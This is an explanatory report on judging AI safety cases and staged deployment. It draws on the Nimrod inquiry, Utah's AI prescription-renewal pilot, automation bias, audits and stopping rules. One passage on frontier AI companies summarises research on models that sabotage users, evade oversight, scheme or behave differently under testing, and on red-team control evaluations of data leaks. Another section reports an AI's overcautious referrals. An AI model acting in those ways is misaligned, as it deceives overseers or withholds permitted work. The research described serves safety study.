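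Consumer Reports and the Alliance disagreed about who should check the safety case. Under Regulation No. 185, the authority that approves the vehicle checks it, while under the GTR the assessor depends on the country, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator mostly steps in once the vehicles are on the road. Consumer Reports warned that without independent evaluation a safety case could become "a documentation exercise", with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its system is safe enough. The Alliance argued that no country yet has the expertise to assess safety cases in the depth the draft requires, and that waiting for approval would delay vehicles that could save lives.

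The Alliance also objected to the draft's requirement that an automated system's driving "shall not cause collisions". Taken literally, this sets the acceptable failure rate at zero, which is impossible to meet. The Alliance preferred to rely on the absence of unreasonable risk, since sensors get blocked and cars need distance to stop. The objection is reasonable, but "unreasonable" is just as hard to measure as "careful", so the change would leave the acceptable failure rate undefined.

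### How confident to be in an argument

Any step in a safety case can be wrong, so reviewers have to judge how much to trust the whole case. One method is to search for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false even though the evidence for it is genuine. In the X-ray outline, the automatic stop depends on the share of films the AI classifies as normal. A fault that made the AI miss tumours while flagging more healthy films could leave that share unchanged, and the AI would keep running. The group has to either address this defeater, perhaps by having radiologists check a sample of films each day, or record it as a doubt it has accepted. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study the safety of computer systems, made defeaters central to a method they call Assurance 2.0.

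Other researchers attach probabilities to the claims. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the four claims in the outline. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all four claims are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If the doubts are not independent, that chance could be from 80%, if at most one claim can be false, to 95%, if the claims are either all true or all false.

This arithmetic gives more detailed cases lower scores. A case with 20 claims at 95% each comes out at 36%, even though splitting one broad claim into five careful ones doesn't make the AI more dangerous. Reviewers should be more confident in each smaller claim than in the broad one, but they may well write 95% beside all of them.

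Even a rough probability can show where the risk lies, though. Suppose the board is 95% confident that the test films are representative, and thinks the AI could make ten critical misses per 1,000 films if they aren't. Taking the cap as the rate if they are, the board should plan for

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 critical misses per 1,000 films,

which is above the cap. More films from the same four hospitals could reduce the first term but not the second, which contributes 0.5 on its own, so films from the other two should come first.

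A single probability also doesn't show whether the evidence is mixed or missing. Lee and colleagues mention work that uses subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. For the two hospitals without test films, a reviewer might put 0.2 on belief, 0.1 on disbelief and 0.7 on uncertainty. A director who saw these numbers would know to ask for films rather than a redesign of the AI.

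It is doubtful that such calculations can be trusted. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve techniques in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017). They showed that the techniques could produce implausible results, and found that their inventors had usually offered an illustrative example instead of a trial. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify their confidence in an argument that an AI model couldn't help with cyberattacks. They found this hard, but trying helped them improve the argument. The hospital group could reasonably use probabilities to decide which doubt to investigate next, but it shouldn't approve an AI on the basis of a 90% score for its safety case.

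### Nimrod and the case against safety cases

On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the Ministry of Defence had spent nearly four years and more than £400,000 on the Nimrod's safety case, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. In *The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry into the loss, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers.

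The inquiry, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, traced the failure to an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which made writing the safety case a matter of paperwork and ticking boxes. A hospital whose AI has run for a year without a known disaster would be tempted to make the same assumption. Its year would be weaker evidence than the Nimrod's 30, because missed tumours are harder to notice than burning aircraft.

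Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the format encourages confirmation bias, because people told to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She thinks engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe. She also points out that there is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Most of the literature explains how to write them or reports personal opinions of them.

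Better evidence that safety cases reduce accidents would be hard to get. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people, but it changed the regulator and other rules at about the same time, so nobody could say how much of any later fall in accidents was due to the safety cases. Regulators also can't easily assign half of all platforms to operate without safety cases for comparison.

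Defenders of safety cases usually answer the charge of bias with independent review, but in the Nimrod case the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser and the document still missed the fire risk. Using a separate company evidently isn't enough. Reviewers also need access to the underlying evidence, enough time to read it, and the power to refuse approval, and their fee shouldn't depend on their decision. The UN driving rules may have left some of this open. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that the draft didn't specify whether reviewers must come from outside the company, what qualifications they need, or who is responsible if they approve a system that later proves dangerous.

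A second reply is to record the arguments against the system alongside those for it. Haddon-Cave suggested the name "risk case" for this reason. The hospital group could pay two radiologists to write the strongest case against its AI, and require the board to answer each point in writing. Objections would then be harder to ignore, although a group could still choose critics who were likely to raise only weak objections.

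Neither reply shows that safety cases reduce accidents, and the Nimrod inquiry can't settle that question. It found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss, so it blamed how the safety case was done, not the idea of safety cases. The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, according to *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), a statement from that December. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, gave perhaps the best defence of safety cases when he said they were meant as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves" (quoted in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*).

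A safety case at least puts in writing the argument that a board would otherwise rely on unwritten when it approves an AI. Lee and colleagues set out their reasoning step by step in the tender study, so readers can see that its threshold has no justification. If they had reported only that the AI "performed as well as human reviewers", the problem would have been much harder to spot.

### Safety cases at AI companies

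Frontier AI developers adopted safety cases in 2025 and 2026, mostly without setting a limit on how often their systems may fail. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 requires a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels, and before some large internal deployments. An internal body decides whether the case is good enough, and the framework sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk.

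Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) comes closer to a full published case. It argues that Claude Opus 4, then one of the company's leading models, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by secretly working against its users, and rates the risk as "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the 2025 report and agreed with its overall conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning. Critics of safety cases ask for this kind of outside review and published disagreement, but "very low" is not a testable limit.

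Some safety cases avoid failure rates by arguing that a model is incapable of the harm. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether models could evade oversight and reason about their own circumstances. They argue that a model that fails such tests almost certainly can't do serious damage by scheming, and they found no worrying level of these abilities in the models they tested. This argument no longer holds once a new model passes the tests, and the developer then has to show how often its safeguards fail.

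Two papers from 2025 sketch how a developer could do that. In *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, Korbak, Clymer and colleagues imagine an AI agent that works inside a company and must not leak sensitive data. A red team, whose job is to attack the safeguards, builds models that try to leak data in a copy of the working environment. The developer then cautiously estimates the probability of a leak in real use. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues measure how much effort it takes to get round a chatbot's safeguards, then estimate the remaining harm by modelling how many would-be attackers would give up. Both papers are about hypothetical systems, and their numbers depend heavily on assumptions about how attackers behave.

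Self-driving companies have real safety cases and more that they can measure. Aurora, an American company, completed the safety case for its driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston before launching them in the spring of 2025. While working on it, Aurora published the weighted percentage of the case's claims that it had finished. The percentage measured progress, and a truck whose safety case was 99% complete could still have had a fatal flaw in the remaining 1%.

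The frontier developers have some excuse for not using a failure rate. They are trying to rule out catastrophes that have never happened, so they have no failures to count, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The hospital group doesn't have that excuse for ordinary misses, which happen often enough to count.

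## Releasing in stages, with human review and stopping rules

Tests before release can't include a scanner the hospital hasn't bought yet or a kind of patient nobody thought of. A careful deployer therefore starts an AI system on a small number of cases, has a person check every one, and reduces the checking as evidence accumulates. This limits how many people an unexpected fault can harm, but only if the deployer has decided beforehand which results will move the system to the next stage and which will return it to an earlier one.

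### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026 Utah announced the first state-approved programme in the United States that lets an AI system legally take part in renewing prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). A patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle. The AI, from a company called Doctronic, checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national record of dispensed medicines, and asks about side effects, allergies and other drugs. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

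The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. It lists 192 drugs, including antidepressants, blood pressure tablets and blood thinners but no controlled substances, and sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physicians review |
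|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives a renewal |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The agreement names "benchmarks" for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no required figure for any of them. Under Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Even this is a modest requirement, because an AI with four disagreements in the first 250 requests would pass the first threshold although its true disagreement rate could be as high as 3.6%.

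When the pilot launched, the head of the American Medical Association told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions made without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to immediately suspend the pilot, which they had learned of only after it went live. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, since a patient may have developed side effects or no longer need the drug.

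The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and that the state could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. Physician review was a good answer for phase one, but the power to cancel was a weaker one because the benchmarks had no numbers, so nobody could tell whether the pilot had missed them.

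The state tightened the pilot afterwards. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledged that the AI receives records of which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but not necessarily blood tests or a doctor's note stopping a drug, and that these gaps matter most in chronic illness, which the pilot covers. The office still decided against requiring access to full medical records, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic offer to fetch the records or arrange a free consultation, and note why patients decline.

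The office also argued that the drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. That seems inconsistent with the list itself, which includes metformin and statins, both among the memorandum's examples of drugs for which recent laboratory results matter. For blood thinners, the office proposed extra questions about bleeding before each refill and a physician visit after about 90 days.

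According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office later removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets, from the drug list. It also changed the rule for phase two. Each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. Under the old rule, blood thinners could have entered phase two almost untested if the 250 patients had mostly renewed statins and allergy tablets. If the groups are the nine classes on the drug list, phase one will take at least 2,250 prescriptions.

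In July the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In August it was still in phase one. In October Utah added three more pilots, covering refills, pelvic floor therapy and first-time acne prescriptions, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The state also brought in outside evaluators that month, according to Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026). Doctronic's original 12-month term ended in October, and continuing requires a new decision by the office.

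### Three failure rates for one system

Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time, a failure rate of 0.8%, or four consultations. Doctronic's two founders helped write the study. It covered urgent-care patients with new complaints and did not measure renewals, which depend on what has changed since the last prescription.

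The pilot's first five months produced different figures, which Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* both report. Per 1,000 requests, they come to roughly this:

| What the AI did | What physicians thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | The first physician agreed | 655 |
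| | The first wanted more information, but a second would have renewed | 43 |
| | Neither would have renewed on that information | 22 |
| Passed the case to a physician (280) | The physician agreed that this was necessary | 193 |
| | The physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, so by that standard the AI failed on 9%. Counting a renewal as correct if either physician accepted it raises agreement to 97% and cuts the failure rate to 3%. The failure rate is 0.8%, 3% or 9%, depending on who judges and which sample is used. Neither of the pilot's agreement rates, 91% and 97%, would have met the 98% that Utah requires of Legion.

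The second physician saw only the cases that the first had queried, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If the second physician had also read the other 91% and queried 9% of those, at least one physician would have queried about 17% of the recommended renewals.

Physicians who raised a query often just wanted a laboratory result, so a query doesn't mean that a patient was injured. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's three-month update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, notes no reports of serious incidents. In its own analysis, Doctronic rated the disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

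That is encouraging, but Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. The state has since started an independent evaluation. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, argues that agreement rates alone can't show that the AI is safe to work independently. It wants evidence on whether the AI misses clinically important problems. Testers could gather some of that evidence by giving the AI a few hundred made-up requests, some with a hidden reason to refuse.

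### What human review removes

If a person checks every output, the residual failure rate is

AI's error rate × (1 − share of its errors that reviewers catch)

Suppose an AI errs in 2% of cases. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors, 0.4% of cases will still contain one after review, compared with 1.4% if they catch only 30%. The second group of reviewers therefore misses three and a half times as many errors as the first, and a deployer that knows only the AI's error rate can't tell which group it has.

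Reviewers also make mistakes. If the better group wrongly overturns 1% of the AI's correct outputs, it adds almost one percentage point of new errors, and the total rises from 0.4% to about 1.4%. Whether that matters depends on the consequences of overturning a correct output. An unnecessary request for a blood test is a nuisance, but wrongly refusing someone's heart medicine could be worse than the error the reviewer was looking for.

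Reviewers can't catch an error that the available information doesn't reveal. The physicians in Utah's pilot judged each prescription renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a cardiologist stopped a drug last week and the pharmacy record still lists it as active, the AI recommends the renewal, the reviewer approves it, and the case is counted as another agreement between them.

Reviewers also have to catch errors before they cause harm. In phase two, physicians review renewals after the pharmacy has received them. Finding a wrong 90-day renewal on the second day is usually soon enough, but perhaps not if the drug is a blood thinner and the patient has started to bleed. At the invented hospital group, rereading each film within a week would catch most missed tumours in time to help the patient, but few missed collapsed lungs.

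### Over-reliance on the AI

People check less carefully when they expect the AI to be right. Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods at Ohio State University tested this in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (2025). They gave 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses ten historical patient cases and asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, how worried they were that each patient was heading for an emergency. Participants saw either no AI output, the AI's predicted risk, its notes on the patient's data, or both the prediction and the notes.

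Participants did 50% to 60% better with the AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, but more than 100% worse when its predictions were most misleading. Showing the patient's data beside a wrong prediction didn't prevent this, even when the data contradicted the prediction. Most participants were students looking at old cases on a screen, so these percentages don't apply directly to a hospital ward. But the results show that an AI's average accuracy is a poor predictor of how well people will perform with it, because misleading predictions can worsen their performance more than accurate ones improve it.

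Experience helps only partly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
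| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If those last figures were catch rates for an AI that errs in 2% of cases, errors would remain in about 1.1% of cases after review by very experienced reviewers and 1.6% after review by inexperienced ones. Real catch rates might be lower. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main test, which gave reviewers more reason to stay suspicious than one error in 50 cases would.

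Reviewers may also lose the skill that makes them useful. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths called adenomas. In examinations without the AI, doctors found an adenoma 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the decline.

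A hospital can reduce over-reliance by having reviewers record their own opinion before they see the AI's, although this gives up much of the time the AI saves. It can also measure what share of errors reviewers catch by slipping known errors into their work. Twenty such errors give only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 16, the true rate could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. But twenty are enough to reveal a rate near 30%, which is the problem the hospital most needs to know about.

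### Which cases to send to a person

Reviewing everything is expensive, and reviewers who rarely find anything become careless. Routing sends some cases to people and leaves the rest to the AI. The basic rule is to automate a case only when

probability of an error × loss from that error < cost of a review

The rule assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, a review does half as much good, so the left side has to be halved.

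For the X-ray AI, five minutes of a radiologist's time costs about £8 at £100 an hour, and the earlier example valued avoiding a critical miss at £50,000. If radiologists catch half of the AI's critical misses, the AI should issue a report alone only when the chance of a critical miss is below about 1 in 3,000. The 16,000 films that the group planned to leave to the AI average 0.8 critical misses per 1,000, or 1 in 1,250, so most of the expected misses are in films above that threshold, which a radiologist should check.

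The answer changes if the hospital can't hire more radiologists. In the earlier example, its radiologists could prevent one critical miss for every 100 hours they spent reading other patients' scans. Five minutes of that reading would prevent 1/1,200 of a critical miss on average, and the threshold rises to about 1 in 600. Most of the 16,000 films could stay with the AI.

All this depends on how accurately the AI estimates its own uncertainty. If it reports a 1 in 10,000 chance of error on films where it actually errs once in 500, it will keep films it should pass to a radiologist. The hospital can check by grouping films by the AI's stated confidence and counting the misses in each group. It should also send some films, such as those from a new scanner, to radiologists regardless of the AI's confidence.

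Doctronic's AI referred 28% of requests to physicians, who thought 31% of those referrals were overly cautious. One of the founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would save physicians up to 87 reviews per 1,000 requests, but the AI would probably also approve some of the 193 requests that did need a physician. Utah's office wrote that overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

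Routing also fails when cases are referred faster than people can review them. Suppose a radiologist can read 12 referred films an hour. In the simplest queueing model, with films arriving at random, the average time from referral to completed reading is half an hour if 10 films arrive each hour and two hours if 11.5 do. If more than 12 keep arriving each hour, the delay keeps growing. A new scanner that makes the AI less certain could increase referrals this much within a day.

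The hospital may then be tempted to let films wait, hurry the radiologists so that they catch fewer errors, or let the AI keep more films. The last option is the most dangerous, because it shortens the queue but raises the residual failure rate just when the AI is performing poorly. A safer rule is to fix the threshold in advance, put urgent films first, and call in more radiologists or stop the AI when the wait passes a set limit. Utah has a partial safeguard against delays for medicines, since pharmacists there may dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the last quantity dispensed, without the prescriber's approval.

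### Auditing the cases that nobody reviews

Suppose the hospital group lets the AI report 16,000 films a year alone and has radiologists reread a random 10%. The audit covers 1,600 films and takes about 133 hours. If the AI makes 0.8 critical misses per 1,000 films, as expected, the audit will contain about 1.3 misses on average. If the rate has risen to 2 per 1,000, it will contain about 3.2.

These numbers are too close together to tell apart reliably. At the higher rate, the AI would make 32 critical misses a year instead of about 13, yet the audit would show at most one in 17% of years, even if the auditors overlooked nothing. A stricter alarm doesn't solve the problem, because at the lower rate the audit would still show two or more in 37% of years.

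The hospital can learn more from the same 133 hours by choosing the films differently or counting something more common. The table assumes that three-quarters of the critical misses are among the 4,000 films about which the AI was least certain, and that it makes five misses of any kind for every critical one:

| What the auditors count in 1,600 films | Alarm at | False alarm when the rate is 0.8 | Alarm when the rate is 2 |
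|---|---|---|---|
| Critical misses, random films | 2 or more | 37% | 83% |
| Critical misses, random films | 4 or more | 4% | 40% |
| Critical misses, least certain films | 8 or more | 4% | 74% |
| All misses, random films | 12 or more | 3% | 87% |

A targeted audit samples films where errors are likely, which nearly doubles the chance of detecting the higher rate without adding false alarms. But it can't find a fault that makes the AI confidently wrong, so part of the audit should remain random. The hospital also can't estimate the overall failure rate from a targeted audit without correcting for how it chose the films.

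Counting all misses treats minor ones as warnings of serious ones. Other near-miss indicators take almost no effort to collect, such as how often a referring doctor asks for a second look at a "normal" film, or how often a CT scan soon afterwards finds something. In Utah's second phase, the company must track how often pharmacists and patients ask for a physician. These indicators are useful only while they rise and fall with serious failures. If a software update halved the minor misses and doubled the critical ones, the total could fall while patients became less safe.

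### Checking the results as they arrive

Waiting a year to count the misses is wasteful, but applying the same alarm every week gives chance many more opportunities to trigger it. A sequential test allows for repeated checking. In the version that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the hospital keeps a running score. To distinguish 0.8 critical misses per 1,000 films from 2 per 1,000, it would:

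1. Start the score at zero.
2. Add 0.92 for each critical miss, which is the natural logarithm of 2/0.8.
3. Subtract 0.0012 for each audited film without one.
4. Stop the AI if the score reaches 2.77.
5. Accept the lower rate if the score falls to −1.56.

With these limits, the hospital has roughly a 5% chance of stopping an AI that fails at the lower rate and a 20% chance of accepting one that fails at the higher rate. It would stop the AI after four critical misses in the first 700 audited films, and clear it after about 1,300 films without any.

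Even this test is slow when failures are rare. At the higher rate, it needs about 3,000 audited films on average. A 10% audit would take nearly two years to reach that number, and the AI would make about 60 critical misses in that time. If radiologists reread every film, the hospital would have a result in a little over two months, for about 250 hours of work, which is a strong argument for heavy review at the start. After that, a score based on all misses would need only about 600 films, or four to five months of the 10% audit.

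A system that passes can still get worse later. For continuous monitoring, the hospital can reset the score to zero whenever it would become negative, a method called a CUSUM chart. Without the reset, a good first year could push the score so far below zero that it would hide a fault in the second.

### Stopping rules

A stopping rule specifies in advance which result will halt the system, who will halt it and what must happen before it restarts. Without one, the people who bought the AI can nearly always find a reason to wait for more data. Doctronic's agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but doesn't require the state to end it at any particular failure rate.

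Utah's newer rules for AI that diagnoses and treats patients are more definite. In the first stage of the acne pilot, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. The company can apply to advance only after reaching at least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases and handing over every patient the rules exclude, such as someone who is pregnant. After a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to full physician review.

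Stopping after a single event works for things that should never happen. It would be unworkable for failures that the deployer has already decided to tolerate. At 0.8 critical misses per 1,000 films, the hospital group expects about one a month, so a rule that halted the AI after each one would halt it permanently. The hospital needs both kinds of rule:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The AI reports on a child, or on a film from an unapproved scanner | Stop the AI that day and reread all such films |
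| The share of films it calls normal suddenly rises | Stop automatically and reread films back to the start of the rise |
| The sequential score reaches its limit | Return to full review until somebody finds the cause |
| Reviewers catch too few planted errors | Stop counting their review as a safeguard |
| The provider updates the software | Go back one stage |

The last rule addresses "scope creep", a risk that Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, raised about Utah's pilot. According to TechTarget, she warned that a vendor could make significant changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool first received.

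A hospital can follow a stopping rule only if it can manage without the AI. Going back to having radiologists read all 20,000 films would take about 32 hours a week. If the group has let those radiologists go, or filled their time with work that can't wait, stopping the AI means leaving films unread, and the board will be under pressure to keep a faulty system running. Before release, the group should decide who would take over the reading the day after the AI stopped, and rehearse the handover at least once.
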